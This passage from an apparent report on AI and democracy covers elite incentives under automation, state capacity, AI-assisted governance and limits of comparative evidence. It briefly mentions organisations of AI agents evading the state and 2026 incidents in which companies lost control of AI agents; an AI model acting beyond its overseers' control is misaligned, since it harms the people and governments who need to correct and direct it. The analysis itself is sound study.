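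Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, argues that this threatens democracy. Rulers gave ordinary people the vote partly because they needed willing soldiers for mass armies, taxes for wars and educated workers for industry. European countries passed most of their universal suffrage laws around major wars. Democracies then tended to become richer, win more of their wars and handle information better than their rivals, which helped democracy to last. Automation could weaken all of these advantages. Von Knebel thinks the advantage in handling information is the most likely to disappear, since AI could let a central government process far more information than Soviet planners could.

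In simplified form, a powerful elite that cares only about its own interests will put up with democracy as long as

*value of citizens' willing work and service + cost of repression > cost of sharing wealth and power*

Suppose an elite that ended democracy would lose citizens' cooperation, worth 40, and spend 20 on repression. Under democracy, it loses 50 in taxes and influence. The elite keeps democracy, because ending it would mean losing 60 to save 50. If automation reduces the value of cooperation to 10 and surveillance reduces spending on repression to 5, the elite would lose only 15 by ending democracy. Greater inequality would also increase the elite's losses under democracy, because voters would have more to gain from taxing the rich.

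Von Knebel compares the result to the Gulf monarchies, which can fund themselves with oil and give their citizens services but little political power. Carvalho goes further and imagines elites who have no reason to pay for public education or a basic income, but presents this as an unlikely catastrophe that deserves study.

The history only partly supports the argument that people have political power because the state needs their work or military service. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men and many women, after a war in which it had needed both. But New Zealand gave women the vote in peacetime in 1893, and Swiss women could not vote in federal elections until 1971. Norway was already a democracy when it discovered large oil reserves in 1969, and it remained one, so the order of events may matter. Pensioners no longer work or fight, yet they vote in large numbers and governments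 are reluctant to cut their pensions. Their power may depend partly on working relatives who expect to grow old themselves.

The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found that between 1950 and 1990 no democracy fell in a country richer than Argentina had been in 1975. This is only partly reassuring about AI, because all those rich countries still depended on their workers. Von Knebel acknowledges that democracy is too recent, and the samples too small, to separate causes such as wealth and dependence on workers.

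A loss of paid work would also shrink the budgets that fund compensation. In rich countries, personal income tax and social insurance contributions supply about half of all tax revenue. Denmark relies especially heavily on income tax, so it could lose revenue just as more people claimed benefits, unless it taxed profits, capital or consumption more. Consensus institutions would give more parties a chance to block attempts to take away political rights, whereas in a majoritarian democracy a single election could give a party that no longer needed most people's work the opportunity to remove them.

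AI could end authoritarian rulers' dependence on officials. Davidson told Gultasli that people in a chain of command can refuse or delay an illegal order, but developers could build AI systems to obey completely. A party leader with such systems would need fewer loyal officials and could more easily ignore the party. A single-party regime might then become a personalist one, and personalist regimes have a worse economic record than single-party regimes.

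### Despotism or loss of authority

Bullock and colleagues consider two opposite dangers from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks. They use Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor", in which the state is strong enough to keep order and provide services but society is strong enough to restrain it. Outside the corridor is either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that dominates society, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to govern. (Thomas Hobbes used the biblical monster Leviathan as an image of the state.)

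AGI could strengthen or weaken a government's control over its country. A government can control only what it can measure, and AI could let it follow people's behaviour in real time. But if private groups got the same abilities, organisations made up of thousands of AI agents might coordinate better than the state and overwhelm or evade it. Both could happen at once in a country whose government watched its citizens closely but could not control its AI companies.

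Authoritarian states start closer to the despotic side, and poor states with weak administrations start closer to the absent one. The framework gives little reason to prefer coalitions to single-party cabinets in general, because either can preside over a strong or a weak state. It also gives little indication of how likely each outcome is. The break-ins of 2026 showed that companies could lose control of AI agents, which is some evidence for the danger of an absent state, but governments kept the power to investigate.

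### Using AI to govern faster

AI could also help democracies keep up. Van Kersbergen and Vis present Denmark and the Netherlands as countries that responded quickly and effectively to social change by digitalising government. Bullock and colleagues suggest that AI could give representatives a much better picture of what citizens want, and that AI agents could gather information, negotiate and enforce agreements at low cost. Davidson imagines two governments explaining their limits to AI systems, which would compare thousands of possible arms agreements and propose one within a day, leaving the decision to human leaders.

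Such tools would help most when agreement is slow because the subject is complicated. But Dutch unions and employers in the 1970s were slow to agree because neither wanted to bear the loss. When each side is waiting for the other to give in, drafting an agreement faster changes little. AI might help more in such disputes by checking whether employers keep their promises on jobs.

A government that automates its administration passes the automated system on to its successors. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (Peterson, 2026) gives the example of a leader who wants to turn a regulator against political opponents while appearing to obey the law. In an ordinary agency, the leader has to persuade many officials to bend the rules, and some will refuse or talk to the press. In an agency that uses AI to review decisions by fixed criteria, loyal insiders can revise each case until it passes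 the review.

Peterson builds a mathematical model of this problem, in which one government designs the system and a later government, possibly hostile to democracy, inherits it. Clear criteria and good records deter open lawbreaking. After that, making the criteria even more uniform can increase the danger, because insiders can more easily learn what will pass. Later governments may also find the system hard to dismantle. Peterson would still allow AI in government but would limit how freely insiders can test it. The model is not based on data. If it is right, the risk is probably greatest where one election can replace the whole executive, and smaller where coalition partners control different ministries.

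### What a handful of countries can show

The historical comparisons involve few countries, so luck could easily produce the wrong ranking. Suppose consensus democracies handle a shock well 60 per cent of the time and majoritarian ones 40 per cent. A researcher who compared five of each would find the majoritarian group doing at least as well more than a third of the time. Real comparisons are even less reliable, because countries copy one another and the same few, such as Denmark and Britain, appear repeatedly.

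Governments also differ in wealth, size and trust. Busemeyer cites van Kersbergen and Gert Svendsen, who found that countries with high social trust digitalised their welfare states faster. Trust could therefore explain much of what looks like an effect of Danish or Dutch institutions. Van Kersbergen and Vis also chose their two cases for their success, so the cases help to show how success works but not how often similar countries fail.

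Van Kersbergen's current project tries to address this by comparing eight very different democracies, including India, Estonia, Switzerland and the United States, from 2000 to 2024. The project has no published results, but Van Kersbergen expects faster change to strain all eight, whatever their constitutions. If so, the contrast between consensus and majoritarian democracy matters less than the older studies suggest.

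Comparing the same country at different times avoids some of these problems. Dutch federations failed to agree in the 1970s and succeeded in 1982, and Thailand's parliament blocked reform before the crash of 1997 and allowed it afterwards. Wealth, size and trust had changed little in either country. The Dutch electoral system and bargaining body were the same, and Thailand's new constitution of October 1997 left the existing parliament in office. The same institutions can therefore be slow or fast, depending on how bad things have become, but we cannot infer from these cases how a country would respond to a shock outside its experience.

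Studies of autocracies also tend to miss the regimes that failed. If twenty autocracies face a shock and ten handle it well, nine of those ten might survive, along with three of the ten that handled it badly. Someone who later studied only the twelve survivors would conclude that 75 per cent of autocracies handled the shock well, when the true figure is 50. Most of the communist governments in power in 1985 had fallen by 1992, so China and Vietnam are unusual cases.

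Democracies' records can look too good for a similar reason. When a democracy collapses in a crisis, researchers usually count the country as an autocracy from then on. Turkey's economic troubles began under elected governments in the 1970s, but after the coup of September 1980 its remaining bad years counted against military rule.
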